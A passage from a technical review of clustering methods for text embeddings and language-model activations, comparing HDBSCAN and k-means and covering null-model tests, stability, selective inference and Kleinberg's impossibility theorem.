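| 10 | 15.5 (11–20) | 9.5 (7–13) |
| 15 | 11.5 (6–17) | 8 (4–11) |
| 20 | 8.5 (2–12) | 6.5 (4–10) |
| 30 | 6 (2–9) | 5 (4–7) |
| 50 | 4 (2–6) | 3.5 (2–5) |

With a neighbour count of 1, the median number of clusters falls from 32.5 to 4 as the minimum cluster size rises from 5 to 50. Raising the neighbour count from 1 to 10 removes about two thirds of the clusters when the minimum size is 5, but almost none when it is 50.

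The main analysis used a neighbour count of 1, which gives the most clusters at a given minimum cluster size and so favours finding more than two. The sweep shows that this finding does not depend on that choice. Only 11% of the runs gave two clusters or fewer, mostly where the minimum size was above roughly 5% of the responses, and in ten of the twelve topics no setting gave so few. The sweep therefore supports more than two clusters for the new responses, but any specific number depends mainly on the settings.

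One possible reason the count depends on the minimum size is that some metaphors are common and many are rare, so changing the minimum changes how many are frequent enough to form a cluster. In the labels for the 750 new responses about time, 11 metaphors appear in at least 15 responses each, and only four appear in at least 50. HDBSCAN also found 11 clusters for this topic with a minimum of 15, but the match may be a coincidence, because many of the rarer metaphors occur only in responses that list several. If this explanation is right, the data provide no reason to prefer one minimum size over another.

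### Where two clusters do appear

The results are less clear for the shared responses, where the re-analysis reports exactly two clusters under several settings. HDBSCAN finds two with a minimum cluster size of 50, and the eigengap rule finds two when each point has 50 neighbours. HDBSCAN also finds two on embeddings from OpenAI's model with a minimum cluster size of 10.

The re-analysis describes these settings as deliberately coarse, but that doesn't fit the last one, whose minimum of 10 is smaller than the 15 in the main analysis and less than 0.5% of the 2,150 responses. This run is arguably closer to Jiang and colleagues' claim than the main analysis, because it uses the same OpenAI model they did rather than Google's EmbeddingGemma. However, the labels suggest that the two clusters are not rivers and weavers.

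Sample size matters too. The researchers drew three samples of 15 models from the shared responses, to match the 750 new responses about time:

| Method | Shared responses, samples of 750 | New responses, 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC | 16–18 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 2–3 | 11 |
| Eigengap | 1–3 | 14 |

With a minimum cluster size of 50, HDBSCAN labelled every response in these samples as noise. The re-analysis attributes the low counts to neighbouring clusters merging in the older models' responses. That may be right, but then density-based clustering provides little evidence against two clusters in a sample of this size. The case against two clusters would depend on the labels and on a mixture model that tends to produce too many clusters. The labels are much more convincing than the mixture model.

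The responses are also concentrated in the re-analysis. Among the 617 new responses that commit to a single metaphor, 85.1% use a river. The effective number of metaphors, which would be 2 if the responses were split evenly between two, is only 1.86. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded a cosine similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas. The re-analysis rejects the description of two clusters but leaves open whether language models are unusually homogeneous, since neither study has a comparable set of human responses.

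### Benchmarks that score only one family

*Text Clustering with LLM Embeddings* (Petukhova, Matos-Carvalho and Fachada, 2024) compared two versions of k-means, Ward's method, spectral clustering and fuzzy c-means on five text collections. Fuzzy c-means gives every point a degree of membership in every cluster. The study gave all five algorithms the true number of classes. One of the k-means versions scored best in 17 of 30 combinations of vectors and labels. But the study included no density-based method, so it is not evidence that k-means is better than HDBSCAN.

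It does give a warning about internal indices. In these four results, all from k-means, higher internal scores go with worse agreement with the labels:

| Texts and source of the vectors | ARI | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz |
|---|---|---|---|
| News posts, OpenAI | 0.52 | 0.035 | 213 |
| News posts, Falcon | 0.15 | 0.071 | 1,120 |
| Scientific abstracts, Falcon | 0.39 | 0.111 | 34 |
| Summaries of the same abstracts, Falcon | 0.03 | 0.224 | 329 |

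Falcon is a general language model, while the OpenAI model was made for embedding text. Falcon's vectors may vary strongly along directions unrelated to topic, and k-means can form compact clusters along those directions. Petukhova and colleagues suggest that summarising the abstracts removed details the clustering needed. Poor summaries may also resemble one another, which would produce tight clusters that have little to do with topic.

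*A comparative empirical evaluation of semantic clustering algorithms on static word embeddings* (Asemi, Kiani Shahvandy and Houshangi, 2026) did include a density-based method, DBSCAN, and relied on this kind of index. It compared DBSCAN with k-means and k-medoids (which uses actual data points as cluster centres). It started with two lists of nine and six words, then clustered 303 abstracts about libraries and information technology. For each abstract, it averaged the GloVe vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context.

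K-means produced recognisable themes. The largest, on the adoption of digital libraries, covered 43.2% of the abstracts. DBSCAN classed most of the abstracts as outliers. Asemi and colleagues scored the methods with the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between their centres. Both indices favour compact clusters, which gives k-means an advantage. The word lists are also too short to show much about density, since a group of two or three words hardly has a dense region.

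DBSCAN probably failed on the abstracts mainly because it uses a single radius, so the result is weaker evidence about density-based methods in general. In a round Gaussian cloud of 303 points in 300 dimensions, the size of the GloVe vectors, a point has on average 0.06 neighbours within a radius of 21 and about 155 within 24.5. DBSCAN would label almost every point as noise at the smaller radius and join most of the cloud into one cluster at the larger one. Real abstracts vary less evenly, so the change would be more gradual, but a slightly small radius could still reject most of them. Asemi and colleagues limit their conclusion to this collection and their settings. A test of HDBSCAN would be more informative.

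### Radiology sentences

HDBSCAN did better in a study that judged clusters by their usefulness. *SemEnrich* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) clustered embeddings of 184,535 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Radiologists often leave out normal findings, so the researchers used the clusters to find normal statements that fit a report and added them to the training data. They then trained five language models to write reports from X-rays.

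HDBSCAN, with its default settings, put 66,477 sentences, or 36%, into 3,216 clusters and left the rest out. K-means assigned every sentence, with K set to 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000. The scores below are averages over the five models. The first measures general agreement with the reference report, and the second measures agreement on clinical details:

| Training data | COMET | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
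| Original reports | 63.41 | 25.72 |
| K-means, K = 1,000 | 65.56 | 24.26 |
| K-means, K = 2,000 | 66.70 | 27.13 |
| K-means, K = 5,000 | 66.37 | 26.75 |
| DBSCAN | 63.44 | 23.79 |
| HDBSCAN | 67.25 | 27.64 |

HDBSCAN had the best average on all five measures in the main results, but it led the best k-means version by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, often within the variation between training runs. DBSCAN, also a density-based method, did worse than adding no sentences on four of the five measures, so HDBSCAN's advantage does not extend to all density-based methods.

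Cluster size may explain part of HDBSCAN's lead. Its clusters contain about 21 sentences on average, compared with 37 for k-means with K = 5,000 and 185 with K = 1,000. K-means would need about 8,900 clusters to match HDBSCAN's average, and Gulluk and Gevaert did not try that many. But increasing K from 2,000 to 5,000 did not improve either score in the table, so increasing it further might not help.

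The task also suits HDBSCAN, which leaves some points unclustered. Unclustered sentences cannot be added to reports, but this does little harm because the third that HDBSCAN does cluster still provides plenty of normal findings. Its purer clusters are valuable because a sentence in the wrong cluster can put a false statement into a report.

### Student answers

In *Anna Karenina Strikes Again*, Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues (2024) used the labels to help both partitioning and density-based methods. They studied 669 students' answers to two biology questions. Experts had scored each answer against 10 or 11 yes-or-no criteria, and k-means on those scores had produced six profiles for one question and seven for the other. Apart from the profile of correct answers, each represents a pattern of errors. The researchers checked whether clusters of text embeddings from AlephBERT,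 a Hebrew language model, would recover these profiles.

K-means received the correct number of profiles. For HDBSCAN, the researchers tried 40 combinations of minimum cluster size and neighbour count and kept the one with the highest ARI:

| Method | ARI, question 1 | ARI, question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means with the correct K | 0.122 | 0.191 |
| HDBSCAN with the best of 40 settings | 0.037 | 0.038 |

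Both results are poor. The gap between them is less certain than it looks, because HDBSCAN's ARI depends on how the researchers counted noise points. In the six-topic example above, perfectly pure clusters had an ARI of only 0.02 when the noise counted as one cluster. HDBSCAN is also at a disadvantage because it leaves some answers out, while k-means and the reference profiles assign every answer to a group.

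The scores for individual profiles are more helpful. For the profile with the correct answers, the best k-means cluster had an F1 of 0.60 on the first question and 0.67 on the second, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 for HDBSCAN. Every other profile scored lower with both methods. On the first question, two of the six k-means clusters held only 3 and 16 answers, all from the profile with the most serious errors, and the other four clusters held the remaining 650 answers.

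The researchers then combined the profiles into better and worse answers, and report that HDBSCAN's clusters followed this broader division. Measured by F1, however, the clusters matched it no better than a single cluster containing all 669 answers would. HDBSCAN scored 0.72 and 0.74 for the better answers and 0.52 and 0.45 for the worse ones, while the single cluster would score 0.78 and 0.81 for the better answers and 0.52 and 0.48 for the worse ones.

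Much of the failure comes from the embeddings. Correct answers were very similar to one another, while answers with the same error were more scattered and even tended to be closer to the correct answers than to each other. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues compare this to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A density-based method can find the dense group of correct answers, but the other profiles have no dense regions of their own. K-means does not need dense regions, but it can recover a profile only if its members are closer to their own centroid than to the others.

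### Conditions that favour each family

HDBSCAN does best when many texts repeat the same content in slightly different words, as radiology sentences do. The repetitions form dense groups, and HDBSCAN can leave the remaining texts unclustered. The density peaks in hidden layers that matched exam subjects may be a similar case, because prompts on the same subject probably shared example questions. HDBSCAN is also the better choice when groups have long or irregular shapes, or very different sizes, as long as each group is denser than its surroundings and meets the minimum cluster size.

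K-means is more practical when every item needs a label. To track how often each type of reasoning sentence occurs before and after a decision, a researcher needs to count all the sentences. If 77% of them were labeled as noise, the counts would depend on the unusual minority in dense regions. K-means also works better on compact groups in many dimensions, as the two Gaussian clouds illustrated, if K is roughly right and the groups have similar widths.

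Small samples are difficult for both partitioning and density-based methods, but especially for density-based methods with a fixed minimum cluster size. An analyst comparing two models should therefore use the same number of texts for each. Otherwise, a difference in the number of HDBSCAN clusters may reflect only the difference in sample size.

When it is unclear which conditions apply, the analyst can run both methods and compare their clusters. K should be at least as large as the number of HDBSCAN clusters, because a very small K would merge different groups. If each HDBSCAN cluster falls almost entirely within one k-means cluster, and no two share the same one, the methods agree on the dense groups and differ mainly in how they treat the points between them. If k-means repeatedly splits an HDBSCAN cluster, either K is too large or the cluster is too long or too wide for a single centroid.

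## Testing whether there are clusters at all

K-means and HDBSCAN can produce similar clusters even when the data has none, because both can divide points spread evenly along a line. Analysts can check for this with a null model, which is simulated data that resembles the real data but has no clusters. If the real data doesn't get a better clustering score than the simulated data, the score isn't evidence of clusters.

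### Comparing a clustering with a null model

The comparison works like this:

1. Cluster the real vectors and compute a score, such as the share of variance that the clusters explain.
2. Simulate the same number of vectors from a distribution with the same covariance but a single mode.
3. Prepare and cluster the simulated vectors in the same way, and compute the same score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count how often the simulated data score at least as well as the real data.

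If $b$ of $B$ simulated datasets score at least as well, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$. With 99 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

The simulated data need the right covariance because a stretched cloud is easier to cut than a round one. Take a single Gaussian cloud with variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ along its principal directions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, show that the best division into two clusters explains a share of the variance equal to

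$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

Dividing a cloud of points with no clusters into two groups explains 62% of its variance if one direction holds 97% of that variance, as in the raw activations of GPT-2 and Llama. The same division explains only 0.6% if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions.

Comparison with a null model can also reveal real clusters that look negligible. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds in 1,000 dimensions, the true clusters explain only 0.9% of the variance. Clustering data from a single Gaussian with the same covariance explains 0.6%, and with enough points the difference is easy to detect.

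### SigClust

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies this procedure with K = 2 and a single Gaussian as the null model. Its score is the variation within clusters divided by the total variation. Shifting or rotating the data doesn't change this score, so the simulation needs only the variances $\lambda_i$.

These variances are hard to estimate when there are more coordinates than vectors. Huang and colleagues found that, with the original estimates, the test gave far too many false positives when one variance was much larger than the rest, as is the case in raw activations. Using the sample covariance instead made the test too conservative. The problem mostly disappears with tens of thousands of vectors and a few hundred principal components.

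The choice of a Gaussian is harder to fix. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread data may not count as one cluster by SigClust's definition. These are the exact values for large samples in one dimension:

| Data | Variance explained by two clusters | Does SigClust reject one cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 64% | No |
| Evenly spread line | 75% | Yes |
| One heavy-tailed (Laplace) distribution | 50% | No |
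| Two equal Gaussian groups, centres 4 standard deviations apart | 81% | Yes |
| A Gaussian group and a second one, 8 standard deviations away, with 2% of the points | 56% | No |

SigClust rejects the null hypothesis for the evenly spread line, which has no clusters, and misses the small, plainly separate group in the last row. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) reports that SigClust similarly failed to confirm a split between outliers and the other points. Many topics in a text collection are rare, so a negative result from SigClust is weak evidence that the collection has no clusters.

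*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the test to the splits in a tree. Cutting a tree into 1,000 clusters, as Dalvi and colleagues did with BERT activations, takes 999 splits. If none of the splits were real, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 50 false positives, so the analyst has to correct for the number of tests.

### Null models for activations

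Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, replace the Gaussian with a single-peaked distribution that follows the data more closely. They smooth each coordinate just enough to leave one peak, draw new values from the smoothed coordinates, and then restore the covariance of the real data.

They tested the method on 1,000 points spread over a five-dimensional sphere, which has no clusters. Over 100 such datasets, SigClust gave 41 or 83 false positives, depending on how it estimated the covariance, while the new single-mode null gave 7. The single-mode null did worse in another test without clusters, where 50 of the 75 coordinates were evenly spread, giving 12 false positives in 50 runs.

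Scaling activation vectors to length one puts them on a sphere. On a five-dimensional sphere, two clusters explain 14.1% of the variance, against 12.7% for a Gaussian with the same covariance, and SigClust's test counts this difference as evidence of clusters. The analyst can avoid this by simulating unscaled vectors and then scaling them in the same way as the real ones. If the analysis uses UMAP, the analyst can run it on the simulated data too, because it can create false gaps in both datasets.

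Activations from the same text also resemble one another. Okcu and colleagues' 25,000 sentences came from only 1,276 decisions, about 20 per decision, so a density-based method could report single decisions as clusters. A null model that draws every sentence independently would not reproduce this similarity. A better one would give each decision a random vector that all its sentences share, and add a separate random vector for each sentence.

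Tests against any of these nulls can give a significant result for a curved cloud that has no separate clusters. Splitting an evenly filled ring into two clusters explains 41% of its variance, compared with 32% for a Gaussian with the same covariance. A test against Helgeson and Bair's null would also reject the null for the ring, because a ring has no single peak. If activations for the months of the year lie on a circle, a significant result means only that the cloud isn't one simple hump, and is not evidence of a gap between groups.

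### The dip test

The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985, looks for more than one peak in one-dimensional data and doesn't assume a Gaussian. Let $F_N(x)$ be the share of the $N$ points at or below $x$. The dip is the distance from this curve to the closest curve $G$ that belongs to a single-peaked distribution:

$$D=\min_{G}\,\max_x\,\lvert F_N(x)-G(x)\rvert.$$

The usual test compares the dip $D$ with its values in random samples drawn uniformly from a line segment. Its false positive rate on such data is therefore the intended 5%, whereas SigClust almost always gives a false positive. If we remove the middle fifth of the segment, $D$ is about 0.083 in a large sample. In samples of 200 points from the full segment, $D$ rarely exceeds 0.04, so 200 points are enough to detect the gap.

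To use the test on activations, the analyst must project them onto a line. Projecting onto the line through two centroids, which is the natural choice, can create the gap that the test then detects. If we draw 100 vectors with 2,880 coordinates from a single round Gaussian cloud and split them into two halves at random, the halves are about 10.7 standard deviations apart along the line through their centroids. This happens because each vector contributes to its own half's centroid, and these small contributions add up over 2,880 coordinates.

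The analyst can avoid this by finding the line from half of the texts and projecting only the other half onto it. New vectors from the same cloud then form a single hump. The two clusters being compared must also be neighbours. If k-means cuts a line of evenly spread points into three clusters, there is a gap between the outer two only because the analyst has left out the middle one.

A ring gives a false positive even on new texts, because its points pile up at both ends of the projection. The merging test in Advanced Density Peaks avoids this because it works in the original space, but it needs a good estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

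### What stable clusters show

Another common check is to repeat the analysis and see whether the same clusters appear. Restarting k-means on the same vectors tests only whether the algorithm finds the same solution each time. Clustering new samples of texts is a stricter test because the data change too.

A standard measure of instability is

$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,N)=\mathbb E\bigl[d(\mathcal C_K,\mathcal C_K')\bigr],$$

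where $\mathcal C_K$ and $\mathcal C_K'$ are clusterings of two independent samples of $N$ points. The distance $d$ is the share of points on which they disagree after the best renumbering of the clusters.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) studied a version of k-means that always finds the best solution. They proved that the instability falls to zero as $N$ grows if the k-means objective for the whole distribution has one best solution, and stays above zero if several solutions are equally good, whether or not K is the true number of clusters. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains the result.

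Ties between solutions come from symmetry, so the shape of a cloud can determine whether its clustering is stable. A round Gaussian cloud can be split in two equally well in any direction, so different samples give different splits. If we stretch the cloud, the best split runs across its long axis in every sample. The clustering is then stable, even though neither cloud has clusters. On the evenly spread line with K = 2, the clusterings from two samples of 1,000 points agree on about 99% of the points.

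Choosing K by stability can also give a K that is too small. If the data have three groups and two are close together, k-means with K = 2 reliably merges those two. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives a similar example.

Later work suggests that stability is more useful than this theorem implies. In a large sample, the remaining instability depends partly on how many points lie near the borders between clusters, since these points switch clusters when a border moves slightly. Von Luxburg concludes that when the data have well-separated clusters, the clustering tends to be unstable if K is too large, because some border must then cut through a crowded region.

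Ordinary k-means can also get stuck in different solutions on different runs, which helps when choosing K. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) argues that stability often selects the true K if the clusters are well separated and the starting centroids are well chosen. With two distant Gaussian groups and K = 3, for example, k-means splits one group in about half of the runs and the other group in the rest, so the result is unstable. This is a good reason to use stability to choose K when clusters exist, but it doesn't help establish that they exist, because the argument assumes well-separated clusters.

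Stability scores should also be compared with those from a null model. Instability rises with K even for points spread evenly over a square, so raw scores at different K aren't comparable. Stable clusters are better evidence that clusters exist if a single-mode cloud with the same covariance gives less stable ones.

### Brain microstates

A study of brain recordings demonstrates these problems most clearly. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Many researchers run k-means on snapshots of these voltages and interpret the centroids as recurring patterns of brain activity, called microstates. Two arguments for separate microstates are that the centroids are highly reproducible and that a vote among several cluster scores peaks at a particular K.

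von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, tested both arguments on four simulated systems that each trace out a single connected shape. Three are chaotic, including the butterfly-shaped Lorenz system, and the fourth is a closed ring. The researchers simulated each system 50 times from random starting points. They then applied the current version of the vote, in which seven criteria, including the silhouette, each select a K and the median wins.

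The vote selected between 4 and 8 clusters for each of the four systems. The procedure excludes every K below 4, so the lower limit isn't informative and the vote could never have returned one cluster. An older version with 11 criteria selected about 10 to 12 clusters for every system, and it gave the wrong number even for clearly separated Gaussian groups.

The centroids also appeared in the same places from one simulation to the next, much closer together than points picked at random from the same shapes. The stability theorem predicts this for any shape with one best solution, including the evenly spread line, so this agreement is weak evidence of clusters.

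The reasoning from these brain simulations also applies to language models. A model's activations could form a connected cloud, and k-means could then return the same centroids for every new sample of texts.

### How far to trust the single cluster

von Wegner and Hermann also ran HDBSCAN over a wide range of minimum cluster sizes. It found one cluster in each simulated system, and also in 125,000 snapshots from the brain recordings of 50 people. As a control, they gave it four to eight Gaussian groups in 61 dimensions, the number of electrodes, and it found the right number.

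However, they had set HDBSCAN to ignore any split at a distance below 0.35 times the median distance between points, so that it would not break thin shapes into small pieces. This setting makes HDBSCAN more likely to report a single cluster. On the evenly spread line with the middle fifth removed, the threshold is about 0.11, so HDBSCAN can still find the gap of 0.2. With the middle tenth removed, the threshold is about 0.107, which is larger than the gap of 0.1, so HDBSCAN reports one cluster.

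The threshold is stricter for the brain recordings because the researchers used a squared distance there. A limit of 0.35 on the squared distance corresponds to $\sqrt{0.35}\approx0.59$ on the unsquared one, so two groups of snapshots could have a sizeable gap between them and still be merged.

The researchers also linked points over longer and longer distances and counted how many separate pieces remained, a test that doesn't use the HDBSCAN threshold. The count fell smoothly for the recordings and the simulated systems, but for the Gaussian groups it had a clear plateau at the right number. This method could count two crowded regions as one, however, because a trail of stray points between them is enough to join them.

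These results are good evidence against widely separated microstates but weaker evidence against narrow gaps or several density peaks. Running HDBSCAN with smaller thresholds, and on Gaussian groups that partly overlap, would show how small a gap the analysis can detect. The criticism of the vote and of reproducible centroids doesn't depend on the threshold, because the simulated systems are connected by construction.

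### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Analysts often try to confirm clusters by testing whether their means differ. An ordinary test is invalid because the algorithm formed the clusters by separating points that differ. If we draw 100 points from one Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and split them at the middle, the halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. A t-test comparing the halves gives a p-value below $10^{-20}$, although all the points come from the same distribution.

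*Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) reports simulations in which an ordinary test rejected a true hypothesis of equal means 85% to 100% of the time. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) shows that tests on one coordinate at a time have the same problem.

Splitting the sample also fails, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. This method finds clusters in one half of the data, assigns the other half to them, and runs the test on that second half. Assigning the new points to clusters uses their values, so the same border divides them into a low group and a high group. In the Gaussian example, the two groups in the second half would again have means near −0.8 and 0.8.

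Splitting the texts in half works for the dip test described above because the first half is used only to choose the line. All the points from the second half are then checked for a gap, without being sorted into groups. An ordinary test is also valid for a property that wasn't used in the clustering, such as whether a model's answer was correct, as long as the texts are independent.

### The selective-inference correction

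Gao and colleagues correct the p-value by comparing the observed difference only with datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. The calculation has three steps:

1. Slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, without changing the shape of either.
2. Find the set $\mathcal S$ of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
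3. Compute how likely a distance at least as large as the observed one is, given that the distance lies in $\mathcal S$.

Write $\delta$ for the observed distance, $q$ for the number of coordinates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the cluster sizes, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise. The p-value is then

$$p=\Pr\left(c\,\chi_q\ge\delta\;\middle|\;c\,\chi_q\in\mathcal S\right),\qquad c=\sigma\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}},$$

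where $\chi_q$ is the length of a vector of $q$ independent standard Gaussian numbers.

If an algorithm cuts a round two-dimensional cloud with $\sigma=1$ into halves of 50 points whose means are 1.6 apart, the ordinary p-value is about $10^{-14}$. Because points lie right next to the cut, moving the halves even slightly closer together changes the clusters. If the algorithm returns the same clusters only when the means are more than 1.57 apart, the corrected p-value is 0.30. If there were a real gap between the halves and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance above 1.2, the corrected p-value would be less than $10^{-6}$.

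*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the method to k-means. Both versions require the noise covariance, which analysts rarely know. Chen and Gao's 2026 test removes this requirement, but it still assumes independent Gaussian vectors and tests the stricter hypothesis that every point in the two clusters has the same mean.

Chen and Gao applied their test to text embeddings of drug reviews, reduced to 20 principal components. K-means with K = 2 divided 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into groups of 41 and 34. The ordinary p-value was $8.7\times10^{-14}$, but the corrected one was 0.14, too large to support the split. For 300 reviews of drugs for birth control, depression and acne, k-means with K = 3 produced clusters that closely matched the three conditions. The corrected test supported these clusters, with all three p-values at 0.005 or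 less.

A small corrected p-value doesn't prove that there is a gap between clusters. Suppose a model's activations shift gradually as it becomes more certain, with a little noise around each position. Clusters from the two ends then have different true means, so a correct test should reject the hypothesis that the means are equal, even though the activations form a continuum. Selective inference guards against differences that come only from noise, but a test of density is needed to decide whether the border between two clusters runs through a sparse region.

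### A procedure for activations

For a set of activations, these checks fit together in the following order:

1. **Set texts aside.** Hold out half of the texts before choosing any settings. Keep all the tokens and sentences from one text in the same half.
2. **Fix the preparation.** Choose the layer, pooling, outlier rule and scaling, and record them.
3. **Run the null model.** Simulate Gaussian data with the same covariance and the same grouping of sentences into texts. Put them through every later step, including the choice of K. If the real analysis keeps the best score over many values of K, do the same for each simulated dataset.
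4. **Plant some clusters.** Add groups of known size and separation to the simulated data and check that the method finds them. If it misses groups of the size that matters, a negative result means little.
5. **Look for gaps.** For neighbouring clusters, choose a line from the first half of the texts and apply the dip test to the second half, correcting for the number of pairs. Check any gap against the density in the original space, in case the cloud is curved.
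6. **Change the seeds.** Restart the algorithm on the same vectors. If the clusters change a lot, stop here or try a different K.
7. **Change the texts.** Cluster several new samples, ideally from more than one source, and compare the agreement with that of the null model.
8. **Change the layer.** Cluster the same texts at several layers and measure the agreement with the ARI.

Agreement between adjacent layers is weak evidence that clusters are real, because each layer mostly adds to the previous layer's output. If a point's neighbours hardly change between layers, as in the middle of the larger protein models described earlier, even arbitrary clusters will mostly carry over. Agreement between distant layers is stronger evidence. A cluster that appears at only a few layers may still be real, since a model can compute a distinction late or discard it early. In that case, the cluster should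 appear at the same layers in new texts.

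## When a cluster may be called a natural category

After a test finds a gap between two groups of activations, the analyst still has to decide whether to call the groups categories. A natural category has a boundary that comes from the data or the model's processing, not only from the analyst's settings. Statisticians disagree about whether data can have true clusters independent of the purpose of the analysis.

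### Three views of true clusters

On one view, the data come from a distribution with its own structure, which a good clustering method recovers. In *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, von Luxburg and Ben-David similarly want clusters to reflect the underlying data rather than accidents of sampling, and to become more reliable as the sample grows. The best argument for this view is that a clustering can be wrong. If an analyst plants six groups in simulated data and a method returns nine, the method has made a mistake, even if nine groups would be convenient.

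Even knowing the whole distribution may not settle the number of clusters. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives the example of a mixture of five Gaussian components. Two of them share a centre, so the density has only four peaks. The valley between two of the peaks is shallow, so at a suitable density threshold there are only three connected dense regions. The correct count is five, four or three, depending on whether a cluster is defined as a component, a peak or a connected dense region.

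Another problem with counting peaks is that data can support a claim that there are at least four peaks, but not that there are exactly four. Hennig notes that for any distribution with a given number of peaks, there are others with many more peaks that we couldn't distinguish from it with any amount of data.

Hennig concludes that clusters are true only relative to a stated aim and definition. He distinguishes realist aims, which concern real structure behind the data, from constructive aims, which require only a practical division. Even with a realist aim, the same objects can be sorted into real categories in several ways. Men and women are real categories, for example, but their answers to an attitude survey may not form separate clusters. Activations could likewise reflect a text's language, subject and tone, and a single partition might follow only one of these.

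One possible objection is that this lets an analyst choose an aim to fit clusters they have already seen. Hennig accepts that researchers often discover that their definition was wrong only when they see its results, and he says they will then normally need to confirm the new one on fresh data. He also thinks that researchers cannot avoid some distinctions, whatever they want. The aim determines which question the analyst asks, but the results may still not be what the analyst hoped for.

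A third view is that a clustering should be judged by its use. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and how it will be used. The radiology researchers judged their clusters this way, by the quality of the reports that models learned to write.

However, a border can be useful without being real. Cutting the evenly spread line into 26 segments was the best choice for one prediction task, although the line has no clusters. And if the purpose is to learn which categories a model has, a clustering is useful only if its borders are real, so we still have to ask whether they are. There is also little practical guidance on matching methods to uses, as Ben-David complains in *Clustering - What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners are Doing Wrong* (2018).

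Hennig's position seems the most workable for claims about language models. A researcher who claims to have found a natural category has a realist aim and should say what kind of boundary the claim involves. The claim is safest when the groups are compact and far apart, because most definitions of a cluster then give the same groups.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can meet three simple conditions at once. He treats a method as a function $f$ that takes the distances $d$ between all pairs of points and returns a partition. The conditions are:

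- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
- **Richness:** for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- **Consistency:** shrinking distances within the clusters and stretching distances between them doesn't change the partition.

Richness, consistency and scale invariance cannot all hold. By richness, there are some distances $d$ for which $f$ puts all the points in one cluster. All of these distances lie within that cluster, so by consistency $f$ still returns one cluster if they shrink. Any other distances $d'$ can be multiplied by a positive number small enough to make each one smaller than the corresponding distance in $d$. $f$ then returns one cluster for the scaled distances and, by scale invariance, for $d'$ too. It therefore returns one cluster for all distances, which contradicts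 richness.

Forbidding the single cluster would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg proves that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never return both a partition and a subdivision of it, even for different distances. For example, if the method can return rock bands as one cluster, no change in the distances can make it split that cluster into American and British bands and leave the other clusters unchanged.

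Fixing K avoids this conflict, because subdividing a partition always increases the number of clusters. Single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two clusters with the closest members, satisfies scale invariance and consistency if it stops at K clusters. But it does not satisfy richness. Ten points can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and only 9,330 of these have exactly three clusters. If the data have two groups or four, a method with K = 3 cannot return them.

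Other stopping rules violate different conditions. Single linkage with a fixed distance limit is not scale-invariant, and neither is DBSCAN with a fixed radius. Setting the limit to a fixed share of the largest distance restores scale invariance but violates consistency.

K-means fails consistency even with K fixed. Kleinberg proves this for a version that uses data points as centres. For example, suppose group X has 100 points, all 1 apart, group Y has 10 points, all 0.1 apart, and every point in X is 1.1 from every point in Y. With K = 2, one centre in each group gives a total squared distance of 99.1, while two centres in X give 110.1, so the method finds X and Y. Now divide X into two halves and shrink the distances within each half to 0.1. Consistency requires the same two clusters, but keeping one centre in each group gives a total of 50.6, while putting a centre in each half of X gives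 only 13.1. The method now splits X, and Y no longer has its own cluster.

### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem concerns how one method behaves across all possible sets of distances. It doesn't show that a particular dataset lacks clusters, or that no method can find them.

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that the conflict comes largely from how Kleinberg set up the problem. It is reasonable to expect that tightening clusters and moving them apart will not make a clustering worse, but Kleinberg's consistency also requires that no other clustering becomes better than it. In their example, the data have six good clusters, and this kind of change makes a grouping into three better still. This could happen if the six clusters formed three pairs and the pairs moved away from each other. Similarly, the data in the k-means example have three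 tight groups after the change, so X and Y are no longer clearly the best description.

Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the conditions to a score for clusterings. Consistency then requires only that the original clustering's score does not get worse. One score that meets all three conditions is the relative margin, which averages the following ratio over the points that are not centres:

$$\frac{\text{distance to the nearest centre}}{\text{distance to the second-nearest centre}}.$$

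Lower values are better, and the centres are the data points, one from each cluster, that give the lowest average. Kleinberg also found that a looser form of consistency, which allows either the new or the old partition to be a subdivision of the other, removes the conflict.

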